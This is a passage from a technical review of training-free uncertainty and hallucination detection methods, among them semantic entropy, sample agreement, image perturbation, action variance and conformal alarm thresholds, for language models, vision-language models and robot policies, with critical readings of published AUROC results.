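The proposed explanation is that small models converge on common misconceptions when they are wrong and phrase correct answers in varied ways. The results by dataset don't fit this well. Misconceptions should matter most on TruthfulQA, but semantic entropy had an AUROC of about 0.55 there before the reversal, which is in the intended direction. The strongest inversion, an AUROC of 0.30, came from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions on which the models made only 5 errors in 200 answers. If varied phrasing of correct answers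 did raise the entropy, that would also suggest a fault in the grouping, which is meant to ignore phrasing.

The overall figures are hard to interpret because the pooled datasets had very different error rates (93% on TruthfulQA, 74% on Natural Questions and 2.5% on ARC-Challenge). A score based only on which dataset a question came from would have an AUROC of 0.91. Differences in AUROC between 0.47 and 0.64 could therefore come from how a score varies between types of question.

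Self-evaluation performed best in that study, at 0.688, but the paper describes it inconsistently. In the definition, the model rates the claims in its own answer, while the discussion attributes the result to similarity between responses and counts its compute as five passes. The result is therefore weak evidence that asking a model about its answer works better than comparing samples.

Datta and colleagues compared SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy with a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. Across five languages and four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the classifier did better overall. Its advantage depended on labelled answers in the language being tested, and a classifier trained only on English did poorly on the others. Agreement scores need no such labels, although native speakers helped choose the similarity threshold that this version of semantic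 entropy used to group answers.

### The cost of sampling

Kossen and colleagues estimate that semantic entropy takes 5 to 10 times as much computation as ordinary generation. Most of the time is spent generating the answers. When Li and colleagues timed semantic entropy with Llama-3.2-3B, 100 questions took about 444 seconds, including only about 7 seconds to compare and score the answers.

Perplexity took 4.5 seconds in the same tests, but this figure appears to exclude the time spent generating the answer. If one answer takes a fifth as long as five samples, answering 100 questions takes about 87 seconds. The total time is then roughly 92 seconds with perplexity and 531 seconds with semantic entropy, which is nearly six times as long.

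Grouping takes more computation when the answers differ more in meaning. If each new answer is compared with one member of every existing group, ten answers with the same meaning require 9 comparisons and ten with different meanings require 45. Each comparison takes up to two runs of the NLI model, one in each direction.

#### Bayesian estimation with fewer samples

Ciosek and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by estimating the entropy more carefully. The counting formula gives 0 nats whenever all the samples agree, even though two matching answers are much weaker evidence than ten that the model always gives the same answer.

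Their method starts with a belief about how probability might be spread over K possible meanings and updates it with each sample. In the basic version, this belief is a Dirichlet distribution with a setting α, which acts like α imaginary earlier samples of each meaning. The expected entropy after N real samples is:

E[H] = ψ(1 + Kα + N) − Σ [(α + c_j)/(Kα + N)] ψ(α + c_j + 1)

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is similar to the logarithm. With three possible meanings and α = 1, the estimate is 0.83 nats after one sample, 0.78 after two that agree, and 0.47 after ten that agree. The estimate falls as more samples agree, while the counting formula gives zero in all three cases.

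The full method also uses sequence probabilities. The probability of a meaning must be at least the total probability of the distinct wordings sampled for it. If the first answer has a probability of 0.95, its meaning has at least that probability, so with three meanings the entropy can't exceed 0.23 nats. The program excludes every distribution that violates these minimum probabilities before it computes the average.

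The number of possible meanings, K, is usually unknown, so the method averages over several values of K, using frequencies from a small separate dataset. It can also keep sampling answers to each question until the variance of the estimate is low enough. Sampling might stop after two answers for an easy question, which leaves more samples for hard ones.

Ciosek and colleagues report that this matched the AUROC of the original method with 59% of the samples, or about six instead of ten. They were surprised to find that even a single sample was useful. Including sequence probabilities in the calculation helps explain this result. With one sample, the counts are the same for every question, so the score depends only on that answer's probability and is effectively a token score.

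Building the dataset of meaning counts doesn't require graded answers, so the method can work without labels if α and the stopping level are also set without them. A better estimator needs fewer samples but estimates the same quantity, so even a perfect estimate would be close to zero when the model confidently repeats an error.

#### Probes for semantic entropy

Kossen and colleagues avoid sampling in everyday use by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's hidden states. For each training question, they generate a greedy answer and save the hidden state at a chosen layer and token. They then draw ten samples at temperature 1 and compute the counting version of semantic entropy.

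The next step splits the training questions into high- and low-entropy groups at the threshold that minimizes squared variation within the groups. A logistic regression probe then learns to predict a question's group from the hidden state. Scoring a new question takes only one ordinary pass through the model and a small calculation. The probe can use the hidden state at the question's last token, so it can estimate uncertainty before the model starts to answer.

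These probes are not training-free in the ordinary sense, because they require collecting a dataset and fitting a detector's weights. The training targets come from disagreement among the model's own sampled answers, so no one has to label answers as right or wrong. But the weights are specific to one model and layer, and they can fail on questions unlike those in training. An agreement score computed from fresh samples has no fitted weights that could become outdated.

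In tests on question answering, the probes generalised better to new tasks than probes trained to predict correctness, but performed worse than the sampling methods they replace. Probes trained on entropy also miss the errors that entropy misses. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the question enters the training set as an example of low uncertainty.

Li and colleagues' implementation trains the probe directly on whether answers are correct, so its average AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.78 belong with the results of other learned detectors and don't test this label-free approach.

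### Errors on which the samples agree

Agreement reveals an error only when the model sometimes gives a different answer. In the earlier example where "Sydney" had a probability of 0.95, ten draws without top-p sampling would all be "Sydney" about 60% of the time. A thousand draws would include the rare "Canberra" answers, but the entropy would still settle near 0.20 nats.

The TruthfulQA results are consistent with this problem. In the tests by Li and colleagues, semantic entropy scored 0.71 to 0.79 on TriviaQA but only 0.54 to 0.60 on TruthfulQA. The contradiction version of SelfCheckGPT fell from 0.83–0.92 to 0.66–0.67. Its lower scores are still better than guessing, so the models don't repeat every popular falsehood in every sample.

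A related problem arises within long answers. If a model falsely writes that a scientist was born in Vienna, it may then invent a Viennese school and teacher. Samples that continue from the false sentence are likely to agree with it because it is part of their context.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tested whether semantic entropy falls in such runs of false claims. Four Qwen3 models wrote long factual answers, and a Claude model with web search checked each claim. The study then compared the first unsupported claim with the unsupported claims that directly followed it.

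| Model | Mean entropy, first false claim (nats) | Mean entropy, following false claims (nats) | Number of first claims | Number of following claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | 763 | 4,588 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | 737 | 2,754 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | 708 | 2,110 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | 650 | 1,448 |

When nine sampled answers match and one differs, the entropy is 0.33 nats. Entropy was 28% to 34% lower on later false claims than on the first ones, and there were almost four times as many later ones. An alarm set to catch most of the first false claims would therefore miss more of the later ones.

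The evidence does not fully support Chakrabarti's claim that semantic entropy is blind to these later errors, because the comparison includes only false claims. If entropy also falls on true claims later in an answer, the score could still rank false claims above true ones. An AUROC for early and late claims would settle this, but the paper does not include such a direct comparison of detectors. The labels also depend on one automated checker.

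The study provides better evidence that errors cluster. In answers that contained both true and false claims, Qwen3-8B's next claim was false 50% of the time after a false claim and 29% of the time after a true one. The ratio of the first rate to the second grew with model size, from 1.08 for the smallest model to 1.71 for Qwen3-8B. This result is part of the case for the paper's title, but the larger models were more accurate overall, with the share of supported claims on the same set of prompts rising from 37% for Qwen3-0.6B to 75% for Qwen3-32B.

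Checking claims separately could help with these runs of errors. Kossen and colleagues describe earlier methods that split a paragraph into individual facts and measure the uncertainty of each one. Asking "Where did she go to school?" in a new conversation removes the false birthplace from the context, so the samples can disagree again. This requires another batch of samples for every fact. It also won't help if the model learned the false birthplace during training, because each new conversation will start from the same mistake. Finding such errors requires outside information, such as a retrieved document or a model that learned the fact correctly.

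## What changes when the model answers about an image

An image gives a VLM outside information along with the question. It can prevent an error only if the model interprets it correctly and uses it to answer. If the model misinterprets the image or doesn't use it, new kinds of errors become possible, and some of them don't make the answers any less certain.

### Errors that come from the image

Suppose a photo shows a green banana, and the question is "What colour is the banana?" The visual encoder may misread the colour, for instance because of warm lighting. The photo may be too dark to tell. Or the model may answer "yellow" out of habit, because most bananas in its training text were yellow, whatever the photo shows. These invented probabilities show what each case might look like:

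| Case | Green | Yellow | Brown | Entropy (nats) | Chance that two draws match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photo, read correctly | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 92% |
| Colour misread narrowly | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.76 | 53% |
| Colour misread with confidence | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 92% |
| Photo too dark | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 1.07 | 35% |
| Answer from habit | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 89% |

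Entropy rises and agreement falls when the photo is too dark or the misreading is narrow. The confident misreading gets exactly the same scores as the correct answer, and the habitual answer is only slightly more uncertain. Errors from habit aren't always this hard to detect. Mugs come in many colours, so a model that ignored the photo when asked a mug's colour would probably spread its probability widely, raising entropy and lowering agreement.

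A model may also reply that the photo is too dark to tell. Ten such replies all mean the same thing, so semantic entropy is zero even though the photo is useless.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-UQBench*, tested how uncertainty scores respond to poor photos. They compared 150 poor photos with 150 clear ones from VizWiz, a collection of photos and questions from blind people. With ten samples per question, semantic entropy separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.87 across nine models. It did worse (0.66 to 0.81) on questions that the image didn't settle, usually because the question could refer to several things. These figures measure how well semantic entropy identifies difficult inputs, not wrong answers.

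On some models, the length of the answer was a better guide than semantic entropy. Word count alone reached 0.87 on Gemma 4 12B and 0.78 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, while semantic entropy reached 0.77 and 0.67. The two models refused to answer on about 71% and 46% of the poor photos, but on only 3% and 2% of the clear ones. A user can recognize these refusals by reading the answer, without an uncertainty score. Once Wang and colleagues controlled for length, the best agreement score reached only 0.67 on Gemma and 0.51 on Gemini.

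### Why resampling misses perceptual errors

The visual encoder normally turns the same image into the same vectors every time, so sampling another answer doesn't produce a new reading of the image. Temperature affects only the choice of words afterwards. If those vectors lead to "yellow" with a probability of 0.96, nearly every sample will be "yellow", just as nearly every sample was "Sydney" in the earlier example.

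In *Visual Semantic Entropy*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in Qwen2.5-VL. They used ViLP, a set of questions whose wording suggests an answer that many of the images contradict, and kept only the questions the model got wrong. To estimate how definite the model's reading of an image was, they converted its final vector for each image patch into a distribution over words and averaged the entropies.

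Semantic entropy was high for the 20% of images with the least definite readings and low for the 20% with the most definite readings. Adding slight noise to the images in the second group raised their entropy. This supports the explanation, but every answer in the comparison was wrong, so the comparison can't show whether noise raises entropy more for wrong answers than for right ones.

### Asking the question in other words

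Rephrasing the question is the easiest way to change the input, and it works on models that return only text. In *Consistency and Uncertainty*, Khan and Fu (2024) first ask the VLM the original question. They then give the image and the VLM's answer to a smaller model, which writes up to five questions that should lead to the same answer. The score is the share of these questions that the VLM answers the same way. The smaller model was trained on ordinary questions and answers, with no labelled errors, so the method still counts as training-free.

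The new questions don't always mean the same thing as the original. For a surfing photo and the answer "water", the new questions included "where is the surfboard?" and "what is the man surfing on?" Khan and Fu still found the score useful, because a VLM that answered consistently was more often right.

They tested a small VLM called BLIP on OK-VQA, whose questions require general knowledge as well as the photo. If a user accepts errors in 20% of the answers given, BLIP could answer 25% of the questions when they were selected by its own confidence. Among questions with five matching answers, it could answer 44%. That 44% is a share of only those questions, so the two figures should be compared with care.

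Only about 40% of the questions had five matching answers, so the 44% amounts to roughly 18% of the whole set. Requiring five matches selected an easier group of questions, but at the same error rate BLIP would have answered fewer questions overall than without that requirement. On AdVQA, whose questions people wrote to fool such models, the selected group was hardly easier. At an error rate of 40%, BLIP could answer 53% of that group, compared with 51% of all questions.

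### Altering the image

An altered image is a fair test only if the correct answer stays the same. A slight blur doesn't change the colour of a banana, but it may make the small print on a medicine bottle unreadable, and disagreement between answers then measures the damage done by the blur. *VIHD* (2026) reports a similar difference in medical questions, where answers about the type of scan usually stay the same when image patches are masked, while answers about details change more easily.

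*VL-Uncertainty* (Zhang, Zhang and Zheng, 2024) changes the image and the question together. It blurs the image at five strengths, has a small language model rephrase the question five times, and pairs the blurred images with the rephrasings in order from mildest to strongest. It then groups the five answers by meaning and flags the original answer if the entropy across the groups is above 1.

With five answers, the alarm triggers only if they have at least three different meanings. Two meanings give an entropy of at most 0.67 nats (0.97 bits), from a three-to-two split, so the alarm can never trigger when the model answers only yes or no.

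On MM-Vet, a set of 218 varied questions, the method correctly classified 82.1% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers as right or wrong. The figure was 72.5% for semantic entropy with unchanged inputs, 77.1% for blur alone and 74.3% for rephrasing alone.

The best result depends heavily on settings that were compared on these same questions, so the method was tuned using labels. Most of the ten-point gain disappears with nearby settings. Three other ranges of blur gave 74% to 76%, and a larger rephrasing model from the same family gave 73.4%. In later tests on ordinary questions, Ta and colleagues compared the method with semantic entropy across 11 combinations of model and dataset, and it had the higher AUROC in only three. It did better on one set of misleading images, where its AUROC on Qwen2.5-VL was 0.78, compared with 0.73 for semantic entropy.

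Rephrasing a question may cause much of the disagreement among a model's answers. Ta and colleagues combined several wordings of each question with several noisy copies of its image, then grouped the answers by meaning. For Qwen2.5-VL, on average, 54% of the answers in a group came from a single wording, while 39% came from a single copy of the image.

Their own method leaves the question alone. They add slight random noise to the image, with a new pattern for each of ten answers, and group the answers by meaning. They choose a typical answer for each group and compute:

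Score = Σ w_j w_k d(j, k), summed over all ordered pairs of different groups

Here w_j is the share of answers in group j, and d(j, k) is the distance in meaning between the typical answers of groups j and k. If six answers mean yellow and four mean green, and the distance is 0.9, the score is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.9, or about 0.43. If every distance were 1, the score would equal the Gini impurity of the groups.

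The noise accounts for most of the improvement. With the same number of samples, Ta and colleagues added it to ordinary semantic entropy and raised the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.76 on Qwen2.5-VL and by about 0.04 on two other models. Changing how the answers were combined, without noise, added only about 0.01 to 0.02.

It is less clear that adding noise tests how the model processes the relevant part of the image. In one experiment, the score's AUROC was 0.71 without noise, 0.79 with noise only on the objects named in the question or answer, and 0.75 with noise everywhere else. Noise outside those objects thus produced about half the gain of noise on them. Vision encoders mix information between patches, so background noise can still affect how the model processes an object, but the score could also be measuring a more general instability.

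Adding slight noise to copies of the image should help most in detecting narrow misreadings, because a small change can alter the answer. It can't help if the model ignores the image completely, since the model will give the same answer, such as "yellow", for every copy.

For that case, it makes more sense to hide the relevant part of the image and see whether anything changes. VAUQ, one of the methods that Wang and colleagues tested, masks the patches that receive the most attention. Its score is H − α(H_masked − H), where H is the mean token entropy of the answer, H_masked is the same entropy with the patches masked, and α is a fixed weight. If masking those patches makes the model much less certain, the answer probably depended on the image, so the score falls.

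Strong learned associations can make this check fail too. With the green banana hidden, a model that had correctly answered "green" might switch to "yellow" with almost the same certainty. In the earlier example, entropy would rise only from 0.19 to 0.27 nats. Comparing the answers themselves would reveal the change. *HEDGE* (2025) describes a related score, VASE, which compares semantic entropy on clean and altered images and so might also miss the change.

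### Yes-or-no answers and long descriptions

A yes-or-no answer is usually one token. If the model chooses the more likely option and the two options share nearly all the probability, negative log-probability, entropy and margin rank answers in the same order of uncertainty, because each depends only on how far the larger probability is above one half.

When the model answers directly, a single pass gives the exact probability of its answer, and drawing ten samples from the same input only estimates it. If the probability is 0.9, all ten samples agree 35% of the time, which would put the estimate at 1. Sampling can add information if the model writes out its reasoning first, or if the image changes between samples.

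In *Reference-free Hallucination Detection for Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2024) report results that seem to contradict this. They tested four VLMs on POPE, which asks whether a named object is in a photo, and measured the area under the precision-recall curve. Guessing would score about 49%, the share of errors in the data. Average token probability scored 77% to 97%, while average entropy scored 49% to 51%.

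The difference arises because the test used answers from the dataset, not from the models. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, a supplied "yes" has a negative log-probability of 0.11 and a supplied "no" has 2.30, but the entropy is 0.33 nats in both cases. Entropy therefore couldn't separate right from wrong answers to the same question. The high scores for probability mostly show that the models could answer these questions, and are weak evidence that a model can detect its own mistakes.

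A long description needs an error score for each claim. Li, Geng and colleagues annotated descriptions that LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote for 500 photos. About 83% of the descriptions contained an error, but only 36% of the sentences did. A detector that flagged every description would usually be right, but the user would still have to find the mistake.

For individual sentences in these descriptions, the best token score reached 42% on the same precision-recall measure, compared with 36% for guessing. The best version of SelfCheckGPT, which turns each sentence into questions and checks whether other sampled descriptions support the same answers, reached 55%. Sampling helps more here than on yes-or-no questions because another description may leave out an invented detail. Sampling still misses details that the model invents every time, such as a fork beside every plate.

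Even a single sentence can mix true and false claims, so *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) scores individual object words. When LLaVA-1.5-7B described 1,000 photos, a score based on the model's attention to the image separated invented objects from real ones with an AUROC of 0.77. The strongest earlier method reached 0.75, and scores based on output probabilities, including entropy and margin, did worse. For this task, where the model's attention goes seems to be a more useful signal than how certain it is of the next word.

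### How strong the signals are

Ta and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of these methods on short answers. They scored each model's greedy answer and drew ten samples per question at a temperature of 1. These are the AUROCs on A-OKVQA, a set of 1,145 questions that require everyday knowledge as well as the photo:

| Model | Mean token entropy | Semantic entropy | Rephrased question | Blur and rephrasing | Image noise |
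|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy beats token entropy on four of the five models, although it came last in the earlier benchmark of language models. The difference may arise because answers about photos are often only a word or two long, which makes them much easier to group by meaning than worked solutions or summaries.

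LLaVA-NeXT is the exception, with token entropy slightly better than semantic entropy in the table and ahead by more on OK-VQA (0.73 compared with 0.69). Token entropy needs only the original answer, while semantic entropy needs ten more answers.

Wang and colleagues found a similar tie on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple objects. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, altered the image or question, and tested whether the scores could pick out the answers that became wrong. Semantic entropy had a median AUROC of 0.72, and perplexity, sequence probability and mean token entropy each had 0.71. The token scores covered only open-weight models, so the comparison isn't perfectly matched, but drawing ten samples for semantic entropy showed little benefit.

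The rise in each score since the original input was a worse guide to new errors, with a median AUROC of 0.61 for semantic entropy. If the model was uncertain about a question from the start, it can answer wrongly later without the score rising much.

Ta and colleagues also tested images that contradict what the model expects. They used ViLP and VLMs Are Biased, a set of 458 misleading images that invite a memorised answer:

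| Dataset | Model | Mean token entropy | Semantic entropy | Rephrased question | Image noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLP | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| ViLP | Gemma 3 4B | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| VLMs Are Biased | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| VLMs Are Biased | Gemma 3 4B | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

On VLMs Are Biased, some scores are lower than on A-OKVQA and others are higher, so a misleading image doesn't always weaken the signals. On ViLP, nearly all the scores are lower, and token entropy is barely better than guessing. Image noise raises Qwen's score considerably there, which suggests that the model makes some use of the photo, but an AUROC of 0.65 is still weak. The paper that introduced the noise method also reports these comparisons and tests different kinds and strengths of noise on A-OKVQA, so the method's lead needs an independent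 test. VL-Uncertainty's advantage also looked large before other researchers tested it.

On ordinary questions about images, AUROC is roughly 0.5 to 0.7 for token entropy and 0.6 to 0.8 for semantic entropy. Robot scores should be compared with these ranges, which come from fairly easy conditions where the model gives one short answer and a grader can mark it immediately.

Learned detectors perform better. *HALP* (2026) trained small classifiers on the internal states of eight VLMs before they generated an answer, and the classifiers for seven of the eight models reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.94. The questions varied in type and format, so the classifiers may partly have learned which kinds of question are hard. *UHP Detection* (2026) trains a classifier to combine several measures of consistency computed from the model's answers. It requires training but no access to internal states, so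 it also works on commercial models.

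## How the scores are adapted to robot actions

A token score requires probabilities, and an agreement score requires outputs that can vary between samples. Language models can provide both, but a robot policy may provide both, one or neither, depending on how it represents actions.

### What each action format allows

OpenVLA outputs seven tokens per step. Six change the position and rotation of the robot's hand, and the seventh opens or closes the gripper. Each token stands for one of 256 bins, so its entropy is at most ln 256, or 5.55 nats. The token scores used for text apply directly to these tokens, and sampling at a temperature above zero gives different actions.

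Pi-0-FAST also produces tokens, but they don't correspond to single joints or moments because FAST rewrites a whole chunk of actions as a mix of slow and fast components, then compresses the result. Token scores and sampling can still be used, but a token's high entropy can no longer be traced to the gripper or to a particular moment. The number of tokens also varies from chunk to chunk.

Pi-0 generates its chunks by flow matching. It starts with random numbers in the shape of a chunk, A, and a network predicts a velocity, v, which is the direction and speed at which to change them given the current observation, o. The program then takes k small steps:

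A ← A + (1/k) v(A, o)

After the last step, A is the chunk of actions that the robot will follow. Ten random starts give ten samples, and there is no temperature to choose. Because such policies have no token probabilities, *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates confidence from the policy's internal features.

In principle, a flow defines a probability density for each chunk. Computing it requires adding up how much the velocity field spreads or squeezes nearby points along the path from noise to chunk. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried this calculation on robot observations in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* and describe the sum as difficult to estimate in high dimensions. The density also depends on the units, since the same prediction for one coordinate has a density 1,000 times higher per metre than per millimetre.

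OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA that Kim, Finn and Liang introduced in 2025, predicts a chunk of continuous numbers directly. The same input always gives the same chunk, so the variance across repeated runs is zero whether the robot is about to succeed or fail. A single chunk still allows other training-free checks. Xu and colleagues tested SPARC, which measures how smooth a predicted movement is. Another check compares each plan with the previous one.

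| Policy | Output each time it plans | Token scores | Sample agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Seven tokens for one action | Yes | Yes |
| pi-0-FAST | A varying number of tokens for a chunk | Yes | Yes |
| pi-0 | A continuous chunk grown from random noise | No | Yes |
| OpenVLA-OFT | One fixed continuous chunk | No | No |

### Action variance

*SAFE* uses four token scores: the maximum and mean negative log-probability, and the maximum and mean entropy. It computes them with the same formulas used for text, but over the tokens from one planning step instead of a whole answer.

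For agreement, *SAFE* draws ten samples and measures how far apart they are. With K samples A¹ to A^K, the score is:

Action variance = trace(cov(A¹, …, A^K))

The trace of the covariance matrix is the sum of the variances of the individual numbers in the action. It also equals half the average squared distance between two samples, so it is a form of pairwise agreement. Three further scores sum the variances of only the position, rotation or gripper numbers. *SAFE* labels all of these "total variation", a term that usually means something else in statistics.

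To illustrate what affects the sum, suppose ten sampled actions move the hand forward by 8, 9, 10, 11 or 12 mm, with two samples at each distance. In each pair, one sample opens the gripper (−1) and the other closes it (+1). All ten samples are otherwise identical.

The squared deviations in position add up to 20 mm², so the sample variance is 20/9, or 2.22 mm² (0.0000022 m²). Every gripper value is 1 away from the mean of zero, so the gripper variance is 10/9, or 1.11. If positions are in metres, the gripper accounts for more than 99.999% of the total variance.

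The next table compares this gripper split with two other cases. In one, the hand has the same scatter in position, but all ten samples close the gripper. In the other, all ten close the gripper and move the same distance forward, but five go 2 cm to the left of an obstacle and five go 2 cm to the right. The token scores are based on assumed 1 mm bins and probabilities equal to each token's share of the samples.

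| Score | Gripper split | Scatter in position only | Left or right of an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action variance (metres, gripper ±1) | 1.11 | 0.0000022 | 0.00044 |
| Cluster entropy, cutoff 0.01 (nats) | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Mean token entropy (nats) | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Maximum token entropy (nats) | 1.61 | 1.61 | 0.69 |

The action variance is 2,500 times higher for the gripper split than for the obstacle, although a 4 cm disagreement about where to go could matter just as much. The position part of the score handles the obstacle better, because it ignores the gripper and is 200 times higher for the obstacle than for the scatter of a few millimetres. The gripper split doesn't affect maximum token entropy, because the highest value comes from the forward movement, which is spread over five bins. Token entropy also doesn't account for those bins being only millimetres apart.

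The choice of units affects how much each number contributes to the variance. In millimetres, position would account for two thirds of the variance in the gripper split. Many policies rescale each number to run from −1 to 1. If that range covers 5 cm in each direction, the gripper still accounts for 99.9% of the variance.

The published results suggest that this also happens in practice. In all eight comparisons in *SAFE*'s simulator tests, the AUROC of the full action variance was within 1.4 percentage points of that of its gripper part alone.

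For a chunk of actions, the score also sums the variances over time, so a chunk of 50 actions with seven numbers each has 350 variances to add. Suppose ten samples agree on everything except when to close the gripper, with five closing it at action 20 and five at action 25. They disagree for five actions, so the total is 5 × 1.11, or about 5.6. If the second five never close it, the samples disagree for 31 actions and the total is about 34. The score therefore depends on how long the samples disagree, and a small difference in timing can add more to it than a large difference in position.

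EigenScore is less sensitive to units than the trace. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, compute it from sampled actions instead of hidden states. EigenScore adds up the logarithms of the variances along the main directions of spread, whereas the trace adds up the variances themselves. Doubling the scatter in either position or the gripper value therefore raises the score by ln 4, or about 1.39. Switching from metres to millimetres shifts every score by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same as long as the constant added to the covariance matrix's diagonal is negligible.

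### Cluster entropy

Cluster entropy applies the counting version of semantic entropy to groups of sampled actions. It groups the actions by distance because there is no language model to judge whether two actions mean the same thing.

*SAFE* forms the groups with Ward's method, which starts with every action in its own group. At each step, it merges the two groups that will least increase the total squared distance between actions and their group's centre. In the usual implementation, the distance between two groups of n and m actions is D√(2nm/(n + m)), where D is the distance between their centres, and merging stops once the smallest distance between groups reaches a cutoff.

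In the gripper example, the five samples that close the gripper merge into one group by a distance of 0.0039, or 3.9 mm, and the five that open it merge into another. The two groups are 2 apart in gripper value, which gives a distance of 2√5, or 4.47, between them. Any cutoff between 0.0039 and 4.47 therefore leaves two groups of five and an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A cutoff of 0.003 splits the samples into four groups and raises the entropy to 1.37 nats. A cutoff of 5 puts all the samples in one group, so the entropy is zero even though half of them would drop the object.

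Once groups are separate, cluster entropy doesn't depend on how far apart they are, so the obstacle and the gripper split get the same score in the table despite their very different variances. The units still matter because they affect which groups the cutoff separates. With a cutoff of 0.2, the left and right routes would merge and the obstacle would score zero.

*SAFE* tried cutoffs between 0.01 and 5 on its labelled rollouts. The best value was 0.01 for OpenVLA, 0.2 for pi-0-FAST and 1 for the version of pi-0 in SimplerEnv. This hundredfold range suggests that a cutoff chosen for one policy is of little use on another, so using the score on a new policy probably requires some labelled rollouts from that policy.

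### From single steps to a rollout

A policy produces one score each time it plans. OpenVLA plans after every action, so 300 timesteps give 300 scores. A policy that carries out ten actions before planning again gives only 30.

The two versions of each score in *SAFE*, the current value and the running sum, can rank rollouts differently. Suppose one rollout has scores of 0.2, 0.2, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, while another has 0.5 at all five steps. The first looks riskier by current value because it peaks at 0.9, but the second looks riskier by running sum because its scores total 2.5, compared with 1.7 for the first.

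Because *SAFE* judges a rollout by its highest score so far, a single brief spike in the current value can decide the result. A running sum of entropies or variances never falls, so its highest value is the total at the end. For rollouts of equal length, ranking by this total is the same as ranking by the average. Using the current value or the running sum therefore amounts to using the maximum or the mean over time, with the same trade-off between dilution and isolated spikes as in long text. Sliding windows are a compromise.

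### A threshold that changes over time

A running sum of a score is higher at step 200 than at step 20 even when everything is going well, and the score's current value may rise during a difficult grasp. A constant threshold low enough to catch early problems would therefore raise false alarms later. Xu and colleagues use a two-stage method to address this. The first stage computes a score, which can be of any kind, and the second sets a threshold for each moment based on the values that are normal in successful rollouts. *SAFE* uses the same kind of threshold for all the scores it compares.

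The method is functional conformal prediction, which Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini developed for curves in *The Importance of Being a Band* (2021). Here each curve is the sequence of scores from one rollout. Park and colleagues collect successful rollouts not used in training, extend the shorter ones by repeating their last score, and divide all the rollouts into two sets.

The first set provides the average score μ(t) at each timestep and a typical spread σ(t). The spread is the largest distance from the average at that timestep, after leaving out the most unusual rollouts. Each rollout in the second set then gets one number, its largest deviation above the average at any time:

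D = max over t of (s(t) − μ(t)) / σ(t)

The last step is to sort these numbers and pick one, h, based on the false-alarm rate α that the user will accept. With l rollouts in the second set, Diquigiovanni and colleagues take the value whose rank from the bottom is (l + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The threshold at time t is μ(t) + hσ(t).

Suppose that nine successful rollouts have D values of 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.6, and the user accepts false alarms in 20% of successes. The rank is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so h is the eighth-smallest value, 1.2. If the scores of successful rollouts average 0.10 with a spread of 0.05 at the start, and 0.40 with a spread of 0.20 during the grasp, the threshold rises from 0.10 + 1.2 × 0.05 = 0.16 to 0.40 + 1.2 × 0.20 = 0.64.

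A score of 0.5 at the start would trigger the alarm, but a score of 0.6 during the grasp would not. AUROC is computed here from each rollout's highest score, regardless of when it occurred, so the rollout with the 0.6 would still rank as riskier. A scoring method can therefore do better or worse with this alarm than its AUROC suggests.

Park and colleagues tested how much a changing threshold helps, using the scores from their own learned detector. These are the balanced accuracies on unseen tasks:

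| Policy | Fixed threshold of 0.5 | Constant conformal threshold | Changing conformal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| pi-0 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.89 |

Replacing a constant conformal threshold with a changing one made a large difference for pi-0 but none for OpenVLA. Token and agreement scores may behave differently, because this detector is trained to keep its scores low during successful rollouts.

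### What the threshold guarantees

If a new successful rollout comes from the same distribution as the calibration rollouts, the chance that its score ever crosses the threshold is at most α. Diquigiovanni and colleagues prove that when the scores are continuous, the chance of staying below the threshold is exactly 1 − ⌊(l + 1)α⌋/(l + 1), where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For the nine rollouts above, that is 1 − 2/10, or 80%. The proof works for any shape of distribution. It also works under a weaker condition, exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration rollouts and the new one doesn't change their joint probability.

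Each calibration rollout contributes only its largest deviation so that the guarantee covers the whole rollout. If each step instead had its own threshold with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the steps were independent, 40% of successful rollouts would trigger an alarm within ten steps.

Guaranteeing a low false-alarm rate requires enough successful calibration rollouts. An α of 5% requires at least 19. With only nine, no finite threshold can provide the guarantee, so the alarm never sounds.

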